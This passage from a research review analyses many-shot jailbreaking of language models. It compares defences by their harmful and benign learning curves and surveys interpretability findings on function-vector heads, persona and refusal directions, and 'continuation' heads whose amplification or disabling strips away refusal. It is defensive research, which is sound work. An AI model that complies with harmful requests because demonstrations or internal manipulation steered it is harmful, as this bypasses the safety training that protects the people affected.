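The total NLL falls by 6.8% before training and by 5.9% after it, so the slope is nearly the same and the intercept is higher. A plot of the total NLL would therefore suggest that the defence had failed, even though the chance of compliance now stays at about 6 in a million.

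Demonstrations still increased willingness after ordinary safety training, because Claude 2.0 had been through that training and complied with most deception requests after 205 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues base their conclusion about training on the attack itself on the NLL. It may well be correct, but the attack's success rate against the trained model would be better evidence.

### The flat benign curve

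In the same experiments, the curve for benign answers was flat after enough supervised training on attacks, meaning that harmless demonstrations no longer made a harmless answer more likely. Taken at face value, the model still learned from harmful examples but not from benign ones, which is the opposite of what a developer wants.

The likely reason is that the model had nothing left to learn from the benign examples. Its training had rewarded harmless answers much like those in the test, so it could predict their style without any demonstrations. For example, if the benign NLL before that training is 50 n^(-0.5) + 250, it falls from 300 at one demonstration to 259 at 30. Training that teaches the model most of what the demonstrations would have taught it might shrink the 50 to 2. The NLL would then fall only from 252 to 250.4, which looks flat even though the exponent is still 0.5.

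The result therefore doesn't clearly show that training affects harmful and benign learning differently. The training had taught the model the benign answers but not the harmful ones, so how much the model could still learn from the prompt differed between the two tests. A fairer test would use a benign task that the training hadn't covered.

The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret. According to a figure caption, the benign slope fell to zero here too, but the emphasis in the main text is on benign answers becoming less likely. Anil and colleagues think the model had shifted towards a different style of harmless answer from the one in the test.

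### A defence that flattened the harmful slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples: attacks that end in an appropriate reply, ordinary conversations, and a few number sequences to continue. Half of the attacks used the model's standard speaker labels, and half used randomly chosen ones.

The table gives results for attacks with the standard labels. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the per-token NLL each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results in the last two columns, which come from the longest prompts.

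| Test set | Source used in training? | Slope after training | Inappropriate replies before | Inappropriate replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | Yes | -0.011 | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful questions 2 | No | +0.010 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions 3 | No | +0.002 | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | Yes | +0.001 | 96% | 0% |

On the random-label version of the insult test, the slope was -0.013 before training and +0.005 after, while the intercept stayed at 0.37. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern. The success rates make the result much more convincing because they show directly that the model had stopped complying.

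The slope on the second set of harmful questions was positive, meaning that more harmful demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely. The model was therefore probably still using the demonstrations, and may have learned to recognise a long run of them as an attack. That would fit the view that training adds a check on a mechanism shared by harmful and benign learning better than the view that it removes a separate mechanism for harmful learning.

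Ackerman and Panickssery measured benign learning with a parity task. Each example pairs 16 ones and zeros with 16 "evens" and "odds", and the model must infer the rule without instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the trained model did about as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its score on a standard test of conversation didn't change significantly.

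### Why the two results disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the varied speaker labels. They write that without examples with varied labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that sees one format could learn to refuse only in that format. But the 2024 model kept its power-law slope even on attacks that closely resembled its training data, so a failure to generalize may not be the whole explanation.

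The length of the training prompts differed as well. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 49 demonstrations for harmful questions and up to 65 for insults. Their tests used up to 48 demonstrations, which stayed within the trained lengths, whereas Anil and colleagues' 2024 tests went up to three times beyond them. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement either, because Anil and colleagues report a persistent slope over a range that includes the trained lengths.

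Model size may also matter. Larger models had steeper curves for harmful behavior in the 2024 work, so a method that flattens the curve of an 8-billion-parameter model might only make a larger model's curve less steep.

We also don't know what happens in much longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the harmful NLL might start to fall beyond their window of 8,192 tokens. They consider this unlikely because the 2024 curves kept the same slope into the hundreds of demonstrations. But those curves came from models without this training, so they provide little evidence about its effect in longer prompts.

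On the first set of harmful questions, the slope was still negative after training. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. This projection is easy to check because Kim and colleagues gave the same chat model far longer prompts.

In a variant of the training, Ackerman and Panickssery also taught the model to predict some of the harmful answers inside the attacks, hoping to sharpen the distinction between real and fake assistants. The slopes became much flatter, but they abandoned the method because the model might learn the bad behaviour. The flattening could also have come from teaching the model in advance how the answers are worded, as with the 2024 benign curve.

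### How much the parity test shows

The parity task is the only direct evidence that the defence preserved in-context learning. The training included number sequences specifically to preserve this ability, and like the parity task, they required the model to find a rule in strings of symbols. The result shows that a developer can remove one kind of learning while training the model on another, but not that the second kind would have survived without that training.

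Unlike an attack, the parity examples also contain no dialogue, no assistant and no behaviour that the model would normally avoid. The trained model would therefore pass the parity test whether it had learned to ignore only harmful demonstrations or any dialogue in which an assistant behaves oddly. A prompt in which the assistant answers every question in rhyme would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

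Long harmless conversations come closest to such a test. The judges rated the trained model's replies to these conversations about as appropriate as the original model's, but preferred the original's in direct comparisons. On one set, GPT-4 chose the original 59% of the time and the trained model 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery think the trained model had lost some of the original's explanatory style and tendency to use lists. Training may have changed the model's style rather than made it worse at following the conversation.

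Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, show why the choice of benign task matters. They distinguish between demonstrations that bring out something a model already knows and demonstrations that have to override its expectations. An example of the latter is predicting how one particular person will answer a survey, given that person's earlier answers. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models:

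| Type of task | Comparisons | Accuracy significantly lower after tuning | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding expectations | 76 | 35 | 7 |
| Bringing out existing abilities | 24 | 2 | 8 |

Many-shot jailbreaking is the first type of task, since the demonstrations must overcome a strong expectation that the assistant will refuse. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations that are hard to override even with examples. If so, ordinary instruction tuning makes models less responsive to demonstrations on harmless subjects as well as harmful ones, as we would expect if models learn from both kinds through the same process.

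Sorensen and colleagues don't establish that the models learn more slowly, though, because they averaged over different numbers of examples instead of fitting a slope. Overconfidence could account for much of the change in NLL. On one survey task, instruction tuning raised Gemma's average NLL from 1.50 to 4.10, but its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. The increase in NLL is also avoidable. When they instead trained the base models on many tasks of this type, NLL was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks.

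A defence against many-shot jailbreaking therefore needs a benign test in which the examples contradict the model's expectations. Relabelled sentiment, which Bigelow and colleagues used, would be a good candidate. The parity task requires the model to learn a new rule, but that rule presumably doesn't contradict any strong expectation the model has.

### Training on short attacks

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training on short attacks protects against longer ones. Its theory uses a network with a single simplified attention layer. The network is given examples of a linear rule that turns d input numbers into one output, and must apply the rule to a new input. An attacker can shift the inputs of some examples by a distance of up to r.

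Fu and colleagues train the network against these altered examples and derive an upper limit on its error. The limit depends on sqrt(M_test)/M_train, where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. Doubling the number in training therefore keeps the limit about the same when the attack uses four times as many.

Their formula for the trained network also implies a cost to benign learning. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Given a long prompt with no altered examples, the network's prediction approaches the right answer multiplied by

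s = 1 / (1 + r^2 d p^2)

where p is the share of altered examples in the training prompts. With d = 10, r^2 = 10 and p = 0.1, s is 0.5. The network predicts half the right value, however many clean examples it gets. It has become robust by relying less on every example.

The shared-mechanism view predicts this trade-off, but the network has no way to avoid it. It can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary prompt, so it can't learn to respond differently to each. A full language model might be able to do both.

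Fu and colleagues tested five open models against attacks that add a string of optimised tokens to a harmful request. Training the models on 20-token strings reduced the success rate of attacks using strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. The models' general quality scores fell somewhat, but Fu and colleagues didn't measure how well the models learned from benign demonstrations.

These results may not carry over to many-shot attacks. If the square-root rule applied to demonstrations, training on ten of them should have been more than enough for attacks that use 30, yet the harmful slope persisted in the 2024 work. The theory also assumes that the attacker corrupts examples of a rule the model is supposed to learn. A many-shot attacker instead supplies uncorrupted examples that consistently demonstrate behaviour the developer doesn't want.

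### Other defences from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On HarmBench, MTSA reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE reduced it to 25%. Both lowered the model's scores on general and long-document benchmarks, and MUSE raised the refusal rate for innocent requests on one test from 9% to 28%.

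According to the main results, the attacks used 32 demonstrations and succeeded 39.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B without a defence. A later experiment in the same paper gives a success rate of only 22% at 32 demonstrations for the same undefended model, and reaches 39.5% only at 256. Results at a single prompt length also can't show whether training changed the slope or the intercept.

None of these later defences has both a harmful and a benign many-shot curve for the same trained model. Ackerman and Panickssery still come closest, with harmful NLL curves and one benign task.

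Dai and Patel found that direct preference optimization stopped harmless demonstrations from increasing OLMo-3.1-32B's compliance with harmful requests. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced compliance further without bringing the effect back. Training can therefore separate a model's general cooperativeness from its compliance with harmful requests. They leave open whether this reflects a change in the model's internal representations.

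### From separate behaviour to separate mechanisms

A defence that involves no training gives the clearest evidence that separate behaviour doesn't require separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues placed a single refusal after the final question, and the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 demonstrations. The defence didn't change the weights, so whatever mechanism had learned from the harmful demonstrations was still in the network. The same refusal was much less effective at the start of the prompt, where the success rate was 58%, and in the middle, where it was 42.5%.

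If one added example can suppress the behaviour without removing the mechanism, training may be able to do the same. The results of Ackerman and Panickssery are therefore good evidence that a defence need not damage useful in-context learning, at least for a small model and prompts of moderate length, but much weaker evidence against the idea that harmful and benign learning share a mechanism.

A failure to separate the two kinds of learning would also be ambiguous, because crude training can damage several mechanisms at once. When Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering the model's activations instead, any change strong enough to stop the attack also disrupted ordinary in-context processing. This could mean that the two share a mechanism, or only that the steering was too blunt.

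Training experiments could still narrow down the possibilities. Researchers could train a model to resist harmful demonstrations, without adding benign examples to protect in-context learning, and then plot NLL curves for harmless one-word tasks that contradict the model's expectations. If those curves flattened while easier tasks were unaffected, the training would have weakened a general ability to override expectations. If the curves kept their slope, the model could have either separate mechanisms or a shared mechanism with a check on it, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which.

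## What has been found inside the models

Researchers can get correlational evidence by recording a network's activations and checking whether some quantity, such as how far they point along a persona direction, varies with the model's behaviour. They can get causal evidence by changing the activations, or switching off an attention head, and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures how strongly a model's activations align with a trait's vector while the model plays economic games, and separately adds the same vector to test whether this changes the model's decisions. Most of the internal evidence on many-shot prompts is correlational, and most of the causal tests used short prompts.

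### Induction heads and function vectors

An induction head is an attention head that, when a token appears a second time, attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes that more likely to come next. After a mention of "Cantonese opera", for example, a second "Cantonese" makes "opera" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed these heads as the main source of in-context learning. Part of the evidence was that removing the heads from small models reduced how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

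In 2023, groups led by Hendel and by Todd found a candidate mechanism that suits abstract tasks better. When a model reads pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", certain attention heads output a vector that summarises the task, which here is to give the opposite word. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it perform the task on a prompt without demonstrations. Hendel's group called it a task vector, and Todd's called it a function vector. The finding came from prompts with around ten demonstrations. The toy averaging model in the 2024 jailbreaking paper is a simplified version of this mechanism.

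Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two candidates in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads in three steps:

1. They recorded a head's average output over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly.
2. They shuffled the answers in those prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer taught the task.
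3. They put the average output into the shuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

They then disabled heads of each type and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads did. Some heads scored highly as both types, so they repeated the test while leaving those heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

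Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which may have misled earlier researchers. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of these function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result when they used the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

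This matters for the argument from a shared curve, which relies partly on power laws in ordinary text. If a network uses partly different heads to learn from demonstrations and from ordinary text, curves of the same form can come from different parts of it. The evidence is indirect, though, because Yin and Steinhardt compared two positions in the text and didn't fit a curve.

### Separate heads for recognising and learning a task

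Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, searched the network for two kinds of attention heads, based on Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning one. Recognition heads are those whose output favours the allowed labels (such as "positive" and "negative") as a group, and learning heads are those whose output favours the right label over the others.

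Yang and colleagues separately disabled the top 3% of recognition heads and the top 3% of learning heads in Llama-3-8B, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. Disabling the learning heads had little effect when the letters in the demonstrated texts were scrambled, which left no mapping from text to label to learn.

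Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads varied. So two harmless tasks can use similar recognition heads but different learning heads, and this could also be true of a harmful task and a harmless one.

On the personality questions used for many-shot jailbreaking, psychopathic and ordinary speakers both answer "yes" or "no", so a model can't produce the psychopathic answers just by recognising the allowed labels. The demonstrations have to change which label goes with which statement. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the learning heads make this change. If the attack relies on ordinary task learning, disabling those heads should weaken it.

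Paragraph-length answers have no fixed set of labels. When Yang and colleagues asked for film reviews with a given sentiment, adding the learning heads' output to a prompt without demonstrations helped more than adding the recognition heads' output. On classification tasks, the recognition heads' output helped more. This difference is another reason to use the same form of answer when comparing harmful and harmless learning.

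Neither study used harmful demonstrations or prompts with hundreds of examples.

### Directions for personas

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes the usual way to find a persona vector, which comes from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen (not the Chen who studied many-shot attacks), Arditi and others. Researchers give a model one instruction that encourages a trait and another that discourages it, then take the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies.

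Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents a chat model's default character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then subtracted the average activation across roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. In all three models, this direction was close to the one along which the roles differed most, and the default Assistant was near one end of it.

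The direction has a causal effect on some jailbreaks. When prompts told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests, between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end lowered this rate significantly. Lu and colleagues also tried a method called activation capping, which only intervenes when a model has moved too far from the Assistant. It replaces the activation h with

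h - v min(h·v - t, 0)

where v is the Assistant direction, h·v is the model's position along it, and t is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and t is 5. A model at position 2 gets 3v added, which returns it to 5, while a model at position 7 is left alone. With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability.

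This is good evidence that a change of persona can cause compliance. However, unlike many-shot prompts, these jailbreaks name a character for the model to play. The four ability tests also don't measure how quickly a model learns as demonstrations accumulate.

Another result fits less well with slow persona inference. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If many-shot jailbreaking works by accumulating evidence about the speaker, the position should change steadily with the number of demonstrations, even when the final message stays the same. But the models wrote their own replies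 in those conversations, whereas a many-shot attacker writes the assistant's lines too, so the two cases may differ.

The axis also leaves out much of what makes up a persona. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Keeping a model at one position on this axis would therefore not prevent other parts of its character from changing.

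### The refusal direction

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. They found this direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The evidence is causal, because removing the direction from the activations stops the models from refusing.

Persona and refusal may be connected. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a model's normal state with five induced personality states based on the Big Five traits. Across these six states, the model's average position on a refusal-related axis varied with the attack success rate. This is weak evidence of a causal link because there were only six states and the researchers had built the axis to predict whether jailbreaks succeed, so some correlation was expected.

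### Inside a many-shot prompt

Anil and colleagues looked inside a model to find out why many-shot jailbreaking still worked with unfamiliar speaker labels. They averaged activations over 1,000 conversations to find a direction that separates the assistant's label from the user's. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for "banana" and "orange" came to resemble those for the usual user and assistant labels, respectively. In one example that opened with a message from the assistant, the model initially reversed the two roles and then corrected itself.

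These results suggest that a model can identify who is speaking from context. The persona view requires this ability, but so does task learning, since the model has to identify which lines are answers before it can imitate them. The model distinguished the roles within a few exchanges, while the attack on harmful requests usually takes dozens or hundreds, so identifying the assistant is unlikely to be the slow step that produces the power law. The results are also correlational, because Anil and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the attack would fail.

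Chen and colleagues' evidence is also correlational. They observed a drift towards the region typical of harmless requests. A simple version of the persona view doesn't predict that drift, since a callous assistant should still be able to tell that a request is harmful. But the axis may reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and if so, the drift would fit both views.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that successful attacks leave much of a model's internal signal of harm intact. They compared harmful requests that two Llama models refused with versions of the same requests that the models did not refuse. Under attack, some early attention heads that normally contribute to refusal became much less active, while some heads in the middle layers became more active. Disabling eight of the early heads raised the success rate of plain harmful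 requests from 0% to over 95%, which shows that suppressing these heads is enough to stop refusal.

The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues plotted only two dimensions of the activations and a harm signal could persist in the others. Also, Yin and colleagues pooled many-shot attacks with several other kinds, so their result may not describe many-shot prompts. If it does describe them, the model still detects the harm but answers anyway, perhaps because it has inferred that the speaker is uncaring or because it has learned to answer everything.

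*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different jailbreak, which uses no demonstrations. The researchers found a few heads that made the attack less likely to succeed, which they named safety heads, and a few that made it more likely, which they named continuation heads. They then amplified three of each in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Set of harmful requests | Success rate, unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
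|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16% | 4% | 64% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

This is causal evidence that some heads promote compliance and others oppose it. Deng and colleagues interpret the result as a conflict between the model's basic tendency to continue text and its safety training. They classified a head as a continuation head if disabling it made the attack fail more often, but a head that represented "this speaker complies with requests" would also meet that criterion. The same explanation may therefore not apply to many-shot prompts, even though they contain a long pattern to continue. Measuring how strongly the continuation heads act as induction or function-vector heads on harmless text would help to settle what they do.

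### An experiment on both slopes

A more direct experiment would intervene on each candidate in the same chat model and measure the harmful and benign slopes each time. The harmful test could use the yes-or-no personality questions, and the benign test could use harmless one-word questions whose answers also go against the model's expectations. Researchers would plot the NLL against the number of demonstrations in the unchanged model, then with its function-vector heads disabled, and then with its position along the persona direction held at its value before any demonstrations.

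| How the model learns from harmful demonstrations | Function-vector heads disabled | Persona direction held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning that doesn't use the persona direction | Both slopes flatten | Neither slope changes |
| Persona inference in separate components | Only the benign slope flattens | Only the harmful slope flattens |
| Function-vector heads that move the persona direction | Both slopes flatten | Only the harmful slope flattens |

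Either intervention alone would leave two of these possibilities indistinguishable.

No study appears to have run this experiment. Bigelow and colleagues came closest by steering one model while varying the number of harmful and harmless demonstrations. But steering only adds a constant amount to the activations, so the demonstrations can still move the model along the persona direction from its new starting point. Holding the model's position along that direction fixed would prevent this.

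The difference appears in the log odds of the harmful answer. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations. It compares steering away from the persona with holding the persona direction fixed, assuming half of the evidence acts through that direction.

| Demonstrations | Unchanged | Steered away by a constant | Persona direction held fixed |
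|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -6.9 | -13.8 | -6.9 |
| 16 | 0 | -6.9 | -3.5 |
| 64 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

Steering and holding the direction fixed have exactly the same effect at 64 demonstrations, but steering doesn't change the rate of learning, while holding the direction fixed halves it. This difference is visible only in the full curves, so testing whether the attack still succeeds at one prompt length would miss it.

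Most of the tools already exist. Activation capping nearly does what the second intervention requires, although it sets a minimum position and the experiment needs a fixed one. There are several practical difficulties:

- The heads that matter with ten demonstrations may not be the ones that matter with hundreds.
- Networks can have spare parts. The 2022 paper on induction heads suggests that a later layer may rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one would have little effect.
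- Later layers may rebuild a direction that researchers hold fixed in only one layer. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.
- Disabling any head may make a model worse in general. Researchers would need to disable the same number of random heads for comparison.

### A persona direction as the output of task learning

If holding the persona direction fixed flattened the harmful slope, defenders of the task-learning view could reply that a task-learning circuit writes its result along that direction. A function-vector head might attend to a hundred callous answers, encode the task as "give the callous answer" and write the result along the direction that researchers call psychopathy. Task learning would then change the activation along the persona direction, which would in turn cause the behaviour.

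This objection is strong, because the methods for finding these vectors can't distinguish a task from a persona. Researchers get both kinds of vector by averaging activations or head outputs over examples, and both change behaviour when added while the model processes a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues found a steering vector for their rotated sentiment labels, which are unrelated to any persona.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a direction represents what its name suggests. The researchers found a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers when it acts as the Assistant, then steered along it while the model played six personas. Averaged over the six, steering moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended replies, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil. The researchers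 discuss the possibility that the direction tracks how closely the model follows its persona instructions instead of what it prefers. Similarly, a supposed persona direction in a many-shot prompt could track how closely the model follows the pattern of the demonstrations, regardless of who is speaking.

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several demonstrations had a weaker effect than vectors from a single question, even after they scaled both to the same length. If demonstrations simply pushed the model along its persona vector, the longer prompts should have given vectors that were at least as effective. They have not yet explained this result, which also suggests caution about that account.

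Researchers could test the objection by extending the experiment: disabling the function-vector heads and checking whether harmful demonstrations still move the model along the persona direction. If they do, other components must be doing at least part of the persona inference. If the movement stops, those heads normally cause it, and researchers could then restore it by setting the model's position along the persona direction at each prompt length to its value in the intact model. If this brought back the harmful curve but not the benign one, the function-vector heads would be acting through the persona direction, and the two explanations would describe successive steps of one process. If the harmful curve stayed flat, movement along the persona direction would not be enough to cause the jailbreak.
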